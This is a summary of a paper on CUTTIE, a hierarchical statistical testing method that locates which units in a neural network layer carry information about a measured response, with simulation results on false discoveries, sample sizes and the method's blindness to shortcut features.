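*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* introduces CUTTIE, which tests a network's units instead of user-named concepts. It arranges the units of a layer in a tree, with strongly correlated units close together. Starting with the whole layer, it tests whether each cluster carries information about the measured response beyond what the remaining units carry. It tests the smaller clusters within a cluster only after rejecting the null hypothesis for the larger one. To reject the null hypothesis for a cluster containing a fraction s of the layer's units, it requires p ≤ 0.05 × s. This limits the chance of any false positive in the layer to 5% if the individual p-values are valid.

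CUTTIE can use either activations, which show which units encode information, or relevance scores, which trace each unit's contribution to an output and so also reflect which units the network uses. The researchers checked this in a simulation with 32 units, where they knew which units were informative and which the network used. With activations, CUTTIE found the informative units whether or not the network used them, but with relevance scores it found only the informative units that the network used.

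The choice of null hypothesis also mattered in the simulation. When some uninformative units had a correlation of 0.5 with informative ones, a marginal test made at least one false discovery in nearly every repetition, while CUTTIE did so in close to 5%. Conditioning made individual units harder to identify when two informative units were nearly duplicates, because neither added much information beyond the other. With only 200 samples, half of them used to build the tree, CUTTIE still detected nearly every such pair as a cluster, but it needed 2,000 to 4,000 samples to identify the individual units reliably.

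CUTTIE tests for a relationship with the measured response, so it is designed to ignore shortcuts, which are units that the network uses even though they provide no further information about that response. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier relies on race or on the background of a photograph is looking for these shortcuts, and would have to test the network's own output instead. The researchers mention that directions in activation space could replace units, which would extend the method to CAVs.
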